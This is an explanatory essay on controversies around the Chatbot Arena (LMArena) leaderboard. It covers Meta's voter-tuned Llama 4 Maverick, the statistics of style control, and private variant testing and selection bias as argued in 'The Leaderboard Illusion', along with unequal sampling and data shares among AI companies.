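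Even careful voters may disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, using criteria like reasoning and organization. The students' agreement never rose above 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues still see some value in such votes, since an even split can mean that two models answer a question equally well. But if most prompts are open-ended, they can hide real differences between models in skills such as coding.

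## April 2025: Llama 4 Maverick and what voters reward

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, another name for Chatbot Arena. The score ranked second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that Meta had not released.

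### Two models under one name

People who tried Maverick soon found that it behaved very differently on other services than on Chatbot Arena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. Meta's fine print described the leaderboard version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Lambert called the advertised results fake. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that second place had impressed him, but the score was now "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

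Chatbot Arena's organizers responded two days after the release by publishing more than 2,000 battles and promising to rank the downloadable version as well. In their statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. By April 12, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had similar scores, so the fall of 30 places was less dramatic than it looks.

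Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one, optimized for chat, also did well on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues later counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the launch. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a rumor that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on services that had not yet set them up properly. Setup problems could explain why the downloadable model did better on one service than another, but not why a different model, the chat-optimized variant, came second on the leaderboard. Training on test questions could hardly explain that either, because visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts.

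The Verge concluded that Meta had not broken any explicit rule, although Chatbot Arena's May 2024 policy had reserved the public leaderboard for models that outsiders could use. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds that, by his account, the team used different models for different benchmarks. This suggests that the practice went beyond Chatbot Arena, but it is not an admission of training on test questions.

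### How the tuned version answered

In the published battles, the tuned Maverick wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. A commenter on the blog thezvi complained that it opened almost every answer by praising the question and often wrote more than 1,000 words in reply to a simple one. The reader might have to read 500 words of jokes and digressions before reaching the answer. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of models, the model answered a question about the time with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, when one sentence explaining that it had no clock would have been enough.

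Such examples don't show which of the model's habits won votes. Some of the site's organizers looked into this the same month. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers, meaning enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones, beat neutral answers 64% of the time and negative answers 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that users had asked the model to make fun of them and enjoyed the result.

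These win rates do not account for which models wrote the answers, so part of the advantage may come from better models also being more cheerful. After controlling for model strength, length, formatting and tone, Chen and colleagues found that emojis had almost no effect. Emojis may therefore have earned the tuned Maverick few votes, even if they were its most conspicuous feature. Friendliness is not always an advantage either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares several collections of human judgments, found that arena voters did not seem to favor polite models, while people in the other collections did.

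### How style control works

LMSYS had introduced a correction for length and formatting in August 2024, after users asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called style control. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model explains each vote only by the difference in strength between two models. Style control also accounts for the length of their answers in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

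For each feature, the calculation divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

*z* = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

This makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. After rescaling the values so that the features are comparable, LMSYS adds them to the formula:

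P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄))

As before, *s* is a model's strength. Each coefficient *g* measures how strongly votes go with one feature. A computer finds the strengths and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. The adjusted leaderboard then ranks models by *s* alone, as if the two answers in every battle had the same length and formatting.

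The method can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's style varies from answer to answer. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, length probably plays a part. If each model's style never varied, no one could tell from the votes whether people liked the model or its style.

LMSYS found that length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Multiplying by 174 converts these to the site's scale, on which one unit of extra length was worth about 43 points and one unit of any other feature 3 to 5. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for formatting rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

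Suppose model L wins 60% of its votes against model C, a lead of 70 points. If L's answers are typically one unit longer, length accounts for 43 of those points. With style control, L then leads by 27 points and should win about 54% of votes between answers of equal length. If L's answers are typically two units longer, style control puts C 16 points ahead.

The correction moved some well-known models a long way in August 2024:

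| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The tuned Maverick fell from second place, with 1,417 points, to fifth, with 1,307. The two scores come from separate calculations, so the 110-point difference doesn't measure how much its style added to its score.

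The same technique can correct for influences other than style. When Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle in May 2026, it found that voters favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a term to the formula to correct for each preference.

### What style control cannot remove

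Even in fifth place, the tuned Maverick was far above the released version, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from the tuned version's tone and personality, which the four features don't cover, or from better answers. Chen and colleagues proposed adding tone and emojis to the formula, and the tuned Maverick was among the models that lost places under this broader correction. But someone has to think of each new feature and find a way to measure it.

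Style control can also take away credit a model deserves. A model that works through a math problem step by step will write a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. If voters prefer that answer because it is correct, the calculation may still attribute part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomized trials. Without them, the coefficients show which features are associated with winning, but not how adding bold text to an otherwise identical answer would affect votes.

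In *What Wins a Vote?*, the largest recent study of the question, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar French government site where Zilinskas works. They measured each answer as it was at the moment of the vote and added further features, including sentence length and variety of vocabulary. One standard deviation more bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold text alone, 19% when they added other formatting, and 11% when they also added length and language. The figure for length was 8%.

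These results don't match those of LMSYS, which found that bold text hardly mattered once it accounted for length. The two studies covered different languages and models, and they also measured differences between answers differently. It seems clear that presentation is correlated with winning votes, but it isn't clear which part of it matters most.

Small effects on single votes can move a model many places in the ranking. An 11% increase in odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%, which is worth about 18 points on Chatbot Arena's scale. When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for formatting alone, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.985, yet one Mistral model fell from third place to 24th. When they corrected for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places.

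Voters do not seem to have become warier of long answers after the Maverick affair. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, based on 140,000 conversations from April 17 to July 25, 2025, reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable.

### Do people vote for the correct answer?

Style control changes the ranking without changing any votes. If people choose a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the model that gave it still gets credit for the win. Surge AI argues that this happens all the time because visitors skim the answers and don't check facts. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

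In one of its examples, a voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning answer was wrong about when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer was right.

The examples are convincing, but the percentage is weaker evidence. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are no substitute for paid evaluators. It also treats its disagreement with 52% of the votes as proof that they were wrong, although many prompts have no single correct answer. The figure's meaning depends on how Surge chose the votes and treated ties. Agreement of 48% would be no better than chance if its reviewers had to pick one of two answers, but random guessing among all four of the site's options would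 produce only 25% agreement.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that search the web, reports a better result. Three experts judged 100 battles and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the users were clearly not voting at random. Users chose the better answer 68% of the time if the experts were always right, or about 80% of the time if both groups were equally reliable and made their mistakes independently. The study also describes a user who preferred an answer with more recent sports news to one that cited Wikipedia, which suggests that some voters do look at content. It nevertheless treats votes as personal preferences rather than judgments of correctness.

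Mistakes that consistently favor long or confident answers do more harm than random ones because they can change the models' ranking no matter how many votes come in. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French site, warns of several such effects. The opening of an answer can influence people more than the rest, a fast answer may seem more reliable, and some visitors may not read both answers carefully.

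Zilinskas and colleagues compared vote-based rankings adjusted for style with outside benchmarks that have answer keys, and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured ability better. If style only distracted voters, the adjustment should have brought the rankings closer to the benchmarks. Good models may also tend to present their answers well, in which case the adjustment removes useful information along with the bias.

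The released Maverick shows that a model can do much better on tests with answer keys than in votes. It ranked 32nd on Chatbot Arena but scored 49 points on Artificial Analysis' index of standard tests, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Formatting affected those test scores too. When Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", Maverick gained a point and Scout gained seven.

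### Is preference what users want?

The best defense of the votes is that people's preferences are part of what makes a model useful. Chiang and colleagues had called human satisfaction the ultimate metric, and it is reasonable to like a clear layout or a friendly tone. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) also points out that the votes are blind, so a model's reputation can't sway voters.

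Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's 2020 argument partly supports this defense. They define utility to include anything a user values, so style can be part of it. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may want the ordinary ranking, while someone who will pass the answers to another program has no use for bold text and may prefer the adjusted ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

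But people vote before they get most of the benefit from an answer. The voter with the cake pans was satisfied when reading the answer and might have felt differently when the batter overflowed. A vote also doesn't measure cost, and a business that paid for every token would care that a model wrote 1,000 words where 50 were enough. Voters may have been right to like the tuned Maverick, but its rank didn't help people who could download only the other version.

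One alternative is to look at which models people use for their work. Willison (2025) reports in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested the rankings of OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models. These customers have real tasks and a reason to choose carefully, and their choices reflect price as well as quality. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Chatbot Arena but first on OpenRouter, where it had processed 1.21 trillion tokens in a month.

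Usage figures have their own biases. Willison notes that a single large customer could change the ranking by switching models. Counting tokens also favors models that write at length, much as the votes did. In June 2026, Arena also moved toward usage data with a leaderboard for agents that goes beyond votes to signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have it try again.

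## April 2025: private testing and the choice of which scores to publish

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a paper by Singh and colleagues from late April 2025, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the months before it released Llama 4. The unreleased models appeared in battles under code names such as "kronus", "goose" and "deep-inertia". Meta then advertised the score of one model, the tuned Maverick, and kept the other scores private. The paper argued that private testing let a few companies raise their scores. LMArena adopted some of the paper's suggestions but disputed many of its claims, especially the size of the effect.

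### An audit by a competitor

Eight of the paper's 13 authors, including the first author and both senior authors, worked for the Canadian AI company Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The others came from universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere sells language models to businesses and had several on the leaderboard, so it had an interest in how the site treated its competitors. According to The Logic, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had already said that the site's test did not show whether models suited business customers.

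Singh and colleagues disclosed Cohere's participation and explained how it had led to the study. They had noticed that Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals, and in November 2024 they asked the organizers why. In the conversations that followed, they learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once. The organizers published a more detailed policy in December, but the Cohere researchers kept seeing code-named models on the site and decided to investigate.

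"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses data covering about two million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Most of the battle records came from Chatbot Arena's public releases, and the site had shared others with Cohere because they involved Cohere's models. The records do not include private variants, which LMArena apparently removes before it releases data.

Singh and colleagues cite Raji and colleagues, Bowman and Dahl, and Thomas and Uminsky when warning that developers can fit their models to a leaderboard without improving the technology. They also adopt Bowman and Dahl's condition that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence of a better model. The critics of 2020 and 2021 had mostly asked what a score measures, but private testing raised the question of who decides which scores the public sees.

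### Asking the models who they were

To find the private variants, Singh and colleagues wrote a program that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. It first asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question that both would get right, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should have had little effect on the ranking.

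When a code-named model's responses consistently identified the same developer, the researchers attributed the model to that developer. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments, and xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each. The researchers found another 16 from Meta in a smaller sample from the leaderboard for models that interpret images. They could not identify the makers of 14 other models.

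A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence of its origin. Several of LMArena's own experimental models answered that OpenAI or Google had made them. Because Llama is open-weight, another company could also build a model on it that names Meta. Some attributions rest on very few answers. "Kronus" named its maker 73 times, but seven variants called "unicorn-engine" named theirs only 18 times in total. Even without those seven, Meta would have had 20 variants, twice as many as Google.

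The count of Meta's variants is probably about right. LMArena knows who submitted every model, and its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a detailed list of the paper's errors that does not include the count.

The sample makes Meta look unusual because it covers only three months, just before a major Meta release. Other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times. Singh and colleagues point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They think Google is unlikely to have reached the top twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. This guess is reasonable, but the dates do not show how many variants Google tested.

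### How much is luck worth?

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants of a model. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will usually be higher than the variant's true score.

If the errors are independent, the probability that all *N* variants score no higher than *x* is *F*(*x*)ᴺ, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single variant does. Dodge and colleagues had used the same reasoning in 2019 to calculate the best of several training runs. A single variant has an 84% chance of scoring no more than one standard error above its true value. The chance that ten variants all do so is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, and for 27 variants it is about 1%. A company with 27 equal variants can therefore be almost certain that at least one will score more than one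 standard error above its true value.

The average gain from choosing the best is the area between the two curves:

expected best − *μ* = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)ᴺ] d*x*

This is always positive for two or more variants, because a probability between 0 and 1 becomes smaller when raised to a power. Singh and colleagues use this formula to prove that best-of-*N* selection violates the Arena score's assumption of unbiased sampling. For two variants, the gain can be found without the integral. The higher score is the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and half the gap averages 0.56 standard errors.

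If errors follow a bell curve, the gain is about 1.5 standard errors with ten variants, 2.0 with 27 and 2.2 with 50. Multiplying these figures by the standard error of an Arena score gives the gain in points. That standard error is about 347 / √*n* after *n* votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equal variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
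|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Testing 50 variants instead of 10 adds only four points if each gets 3,000 votes. More votes per variant reduce the gain, but a company that tests many variants has to divide the site's limited traffic among them.

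The two sides largely agreed about this kind of luck. LMArena simulated battles based on real data from the site and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Ties reduce the standard error, which may be one reason this is lower than the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case in an appendix, using the formula *σ*√(2 ln *N*), where *σ* is the standard error. This formula gives an upper limit on the average gain, and for 50 variants it is about a quarter too high.

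A 13-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to only about 52%. It can still matter on a leaderboard where many models have nearly the same score and companies advertise their rank.

### How quickly does the luck wear off?

LMArena replied that such a bias soon disappears because users keep voting after a model's release. The new votes do not favor a model that was lucky in testing, so on average they will show its true score. How fast the published score falls depends on what the site does with the old votes. If it throws them away, the bias is gone at once. If it pools old and new votes, the lucky ones still count, and the bias shrinks only as fast as their share of the total:

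remaining bias = original bias × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

LMArena wrote that it had previously announced scores after 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", which implies that votes from the private test counted. The following table shows how pooling private and public votes affects the score of a model chosen from 27 equally strong variants, each with 3,000 votes before release.

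| New votes after release | Remaining bias | Standard error of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 7.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 9,000 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 27,000 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

LMArena is right that the bias goes to zero in the long run, but its claim that this happens "quickly" is too optimistic if the site pools the votes. The bias stays larger than the score's standard error until 9,000 new votes have come in, and on average it favors companies that tested many variants.

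Pooling in effect makes the same votes both the validation set, which a company uses to choose its model, and the test set, which should measure the chosen model independently.

LMArena planned a partial remedy. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. With the numbers above, more than half of the bias would remain when LMArena removed the label. A company that tested ten variants would never have its score labeled, although its expected gain would be about 10 points, compared with 13 for a company that tested 27.

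### When the variants really differ

In practice, a company would probably submit variants with different training data or settings rather than 27 copies of the same model, and some variants will be better at winning votes than others. By testing them privately, the company can find a model with a higher true score, and that part of the gain will remain however many new votes are cast.

The argument over "The Leaderboard Illusion" was mainly about this case. To show the effect of private testing, Singh and colleagues ran a simulation that drew the variants' true scores from a bell curve centered on 1,200. For each number of variants from one to 50, they averaged the highest score over 100 repetitions. They wrote that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

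LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result had nothing to do with votes. The simulation contained no battles and did not use the Bradley–Terry model. The size of the gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores. LMArena also accused them of confusing luck, which fades, with real differences between models, and argued that finding the better model is part of a benchmark's job.

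The criticism of the 100-point figure is justified. Choosing the best of ten variants gives a gain of about 1.54 times the standard deviation of their scores, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. The best and worst of ten such variants would typically be 200 points apart, enough for the best to win 76% of its votes against the worst, which is a large gap for versions of one model.

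The revised paper of May 2025 is also inconsistent. The main text still gives a gain of 100 points for ten variants, while the appendix gives 50 points for 20 variants in the same simulation. The appendix result implies a spread of only about 27 points. In its note, LMArena said the original chart showed a gain of 100 points for 20 variants, which matches neither. The abstract of the version for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, gives no figure for the simulated gain. It keeps the count of 27 private variants but no longer names Meta. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues present private testing as the first finding but also omit the simulated gain.

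The 100-point figure came from a simulation with large differences between variants. The Decoder mistakenly reported it as the result of controlled experiments with nearly identical variants.

The appendix contains a more useful example, in which the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points. It treats luck and real differences as two independent sources of variation, so the spread of the measured scores is

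√(true spread² + standard error²)

With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard deviation of the measured scores is √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best of 27 variants should then score about 42 points above the average. Real differences between variants account for 20² / 21², or about 91%, of the variance in measured scores. The same share of the gain is real, so about 38 of the 42 points would remain however many new votes were collected. For 50 variants, Singh and colleagues give a total gain of 56 points, again using the formula that overestimates it. The more exact multiple gives 47.

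*The Leaderboard Illusion* also applies the term "selection bias" to the part of the score gain that persists after publication. Strictly, that part isn't bias, because the published model really does win those votes. The simulated gain of 100 points doesn't contradict LMArena's figure of 11, because LMArena measured only the gain from luck and the simulated gain came entirely from real differences between the variants.

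### Is it good to find the best variant?

LMArena argued that any sizable gain must come from a better model, and that both companies and users benefit if testing helps find it. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said it was "a positive thing" if companies used the tests to tailor their models to millions of people's preferences. Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to care how many candidate models its maker rejected.

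The ranking becomes misleading when readers use it to compare companies. Suppose company A's variants have an average true score of 1,200 and company B's have an average of 1,220, each with a spread of 20 points. If A tests ten variants, the best will score about 1,231. If B has to pick one without testing, it can expect a score of 1,220 and will usually rank below A, although its models are better on average. Singh and colleagues got the same result in a similar simulation.

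Users also lose in this example, because with ten tests of its own, B could have expected to find a model scoring about 1,251. LMArena's defense therefore works best if every developer can test equally often. Singh and colleagues note that developers often finish with several candidates that have different strengths but similar overall results. A clear lead on Chatbot Arena can then decide which one the public gets.

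A more basic problem is that "better" here means better at winning votes. Suppose half of the real variation between variants comes from qualities that help users in general, such as accuracy, and half from traits that appeal to the site's visitors, such as an enthusiastic tone. Then 19 of the 38 points gained from testing 27 variants would reflect those traits. New votes would not reveal the problem, because the new voters would like the same traits.

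Testing also helps users only if the company releases the variant that voters liked, which Meta had not done with the tuned Maverick.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues did not know how Meta's or Google's hidden variants had scored, so they tested the effect themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling the organizers that the two were identical. They submitted only two to avoid wasting voters' time.

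One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that a company could gain several places without improving its model. LMArena replied that they had left out the margins of error it had given them. It reported scores of 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (about ±20), the second two points higher than in the paper. The two ranges overlap widely.

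These margins imply a standard error of about 17 points for the gap, so two copies of the same model would end up at least 17 points apart about one time in three. LMArena was right that the result gives no sign of a real difference, but Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies to rule one out. A company that publishes only the higher score exploits this random variation.

The experiment exaggerates the benefit in another way, because without selection a company would publish the higher score half the time anyway. Choosing the better one therefore gains half the gap, or about 8 points instead of 17. With margins this wide, the average gain from two copies would be about 7 points. A score after 3,000 votes would have a margin of only about 12 points, but the copies had probably received far fewer votes, which made luck more important.

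For the second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

This gap is harder to explain by luck. If the margins were as wide as in the first test, 38 points is a little over two standard errors, so the variants probably did differ in their appeal to voters, although Cohere's own tests had not clearly favored one of them. Subtracting the expected random variation gives a true spread of roughly 24 points, close to the 20 in the appendix. But an estimate from a single pair could easily be off by a factor of two, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the variants from Meta or Google differed.

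### Who knew about private testing?

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an "unstated policy" that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024.

Those rules allowed anonymous tests but did not say that a company could run dozens of them side by side. LMArena implicitly conceded this when it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants. It had therefore disclosed private testing but not its scale. Willison already knew that companies previewed their models on the site, but he wrote that the scale surprised him.

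LMArena also denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, for which Singh and colleagues had found 43 variants (counting models for images) and ten, respectively. They wrote that Cohere had never tested a private variant before these experiments. Cohere's nine tests show that a company could get access once it asked, but not that others knew they could ask. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that the site had told only certain developers about the option. Academic labs may also have had fewer unreleased models to test, so their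 absence doesn't prove that they weren't told.

The evidence of unequal use is much stronger than the evidence of deliberate favoritism, but unequal use is enough to distort a comparison between companies, whatever the organizers intended. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that some of the problems might have emerged gradually, as the organizers made one concession after another to large companies. They were harsher about the companies, calling their apparent willingness to game the scores "a new low for the AI research field".

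### The hidden scores

On the day the criticism spread, LMArena defended its policy in a post on X. It said its rules prevented companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because the site published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison was disappointed with this answer. The rule stops a company from attaching its best score to a different model, but a company that tests dozens of models can still look at all the scores and choose which one the site publishes by releasing the model with the highest.

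If a company had tested 21 models over two months, Willison wanted to know that, along with the scores of the 20 it had not released. The public could not infer those scores from the one that was published. If all the models had scored well, he would have taken this as a sign of a strong family of models. One high score among many mediocre ones would have suggested that the company had tuned its model to the voters' taste.

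Singh and colleagues also wanted the site to publish the score of every variant it tested. Readers need the number of variants and their scores to tell how much of a lead is luck. With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, for example, they could correct for the selection by subtracting about 13 points from the top score. A company could still choose its most popular variant, and variants could still appeal to voters for the wrong reasons.

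Companies have an understandable reason to object, since published scores would tell competitors about models that are still in development.

Other researchers doubted the leaderboard for reasons that did not depend on the size of the simulated gain. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy said he had become "a bit suspicious" after a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the second-best model but disappointed him in use. He also recalled small models with little world knowledge ranking near the top. Reiter (2025), who had complained about weak metrics three years earlier, thought it a shame that academics accepted such rankings instead of insisting on more meaningful evaluation. Both opinions concern the leaderboard as a whole and do not show how much private testing contributed.

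The finding about private variants has held up better than the estimate of 100 points. In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* still cited the finding as a documented distortion of the ranking. LMArena's own figures also confirm that private testing was common, with *Celebrating Community Impact* reporting more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. These totals do not show how the tests were divided among companies, or whether a first-place model was one of two candidates or one of 27.

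## April 2025: unequal shares of battles, data and removals

Private variants gave a company extra scores to choose from and also more visitors' prompts, since every battle sent the prompt to both models. Singh and colleagues argued in "The Leaderboard Illusion" that a few large companies received far more of these prompts than everyone else and could use them to train models for the leaderboard. They also found that the site was more likely to drop open models than proprietary ones. LMArena disputed some of the figures and defended the policy behind others.

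### How often each model appeared

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Each battle has two models, so if the site picked among 50 models equally often, each would appear in 2/50, or 4%, of battles. Singh and colleagues estimated the real rates from the battles their own program had taken part in, using only days with at least 100 of them. For each company, they reported the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day. These are some of the results:

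| Company | Model | Battles that day | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "enigma" (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | "anonymous-test" (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | "gaia" (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | "margherita-plain" (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

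The daily samples are small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for Google's rate and three for Reka's, but the gap between the two rates is far too large to be due to chance.

Still, comparing the companies' highest rates exaggerates the usual difference between them. Google had about 25 models on the site during those months, each with many chances to set a record, while Reka had one model. The large companies also had models that rarely appeared. On the days in the sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini never got above 4.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never got above 1.7%. GPT-4.5 reached its 34% the day after its release.

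LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoyed the site more that way. In its second-anniversary post, LMArena (2025) said it also favored new models so that their scores would settle quickly.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to use the active sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues had proposed in 2024, and said they had seen no evidence that the site was using it. That rule would also give new models more battles, because they have few votes, so it could produce a peak like GPT-4.5's. But once a model's score was precise, the rule would not keep giving it extra battles just because visitors liked it.

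### More battles make a score more precise, not higher

Suppose the site collects 5,000 votes a day. In ten days, a model with a sampling rate of 34% gets 17,000 votes, and one with a rate of 3.3% gets 1,650. By the earlier approximation of 347 / √*n*, their scores have standard errors of about 2.7 and 8.5 points. The second score is less precise, but it is as likely to be too high as too low.

Unequal sampling need not bias the scores either, if the calculation weights the votes as Chiang and colleagues proposed. Arena says in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that it uses such a correction.

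A wide margin of error can improve a model's rank, because the site counts only the other models whose entire interval lies above that model's own. Suppose the leader has 1,320 points and a margin of 5, so its interval starts at 1,315. A model with 1,300 points and the same margin ranks below it. With a margin of 17, that model's interval would reach 1,317, and it would share first place.

Singh and colleagues present a chart in which companies with more battles tend to have higher top scores. The site deliberately gives more battles to models that score well, so the chart does not show that the battles raised the scores. If extra battles helped a company's later models, it was probably through the data from those battles.

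### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data by counting how often its public models had appeared in battles. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta together received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

The paper also compares three groups of models. The last column here divides each group's share by its number of models:

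| Group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

OpenAI alone thus received more than two thirds as much data as all 83 open-weight models together, but the average proprietary model received only about 1.4 times as much as the average open-weight one. The company totals matter more for training, because a company can combine the prompts from all its models to improve the next one. These totals probably understate the share of data that went to companies that tested heavily in private, since the public records leave out private variants.

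Developers can also get unequal amounts of data from equal numbers of battles. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives. If another firm hosts the model, as is common with open-weight models, the developer can use what the site publishes or ask for 20% of the data from the model's battles. After 1,000 battles, a developer that runs its own model may have 1,000 prompts, while one that relies on a host may have 200. Cohere, which ran its own models, received 5.9% of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

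LMArena has made some of the data public and says it had released 1.5 million prompts by its second anniversary. But anyone relying on these releases gets the prompts later than a company that receives them directly.

### Did open models get 8.8% or 40.9%?

LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Both figures are roughly right, but LMArena used a broader definition of "open". The paper's figure, which is 8.9% in the revised version, covers only fully open-source models, whose licenses, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allow almost any use. LMArena also counted open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which anyone can download but whose licenses set further conditions. The paper lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%, and adding them gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

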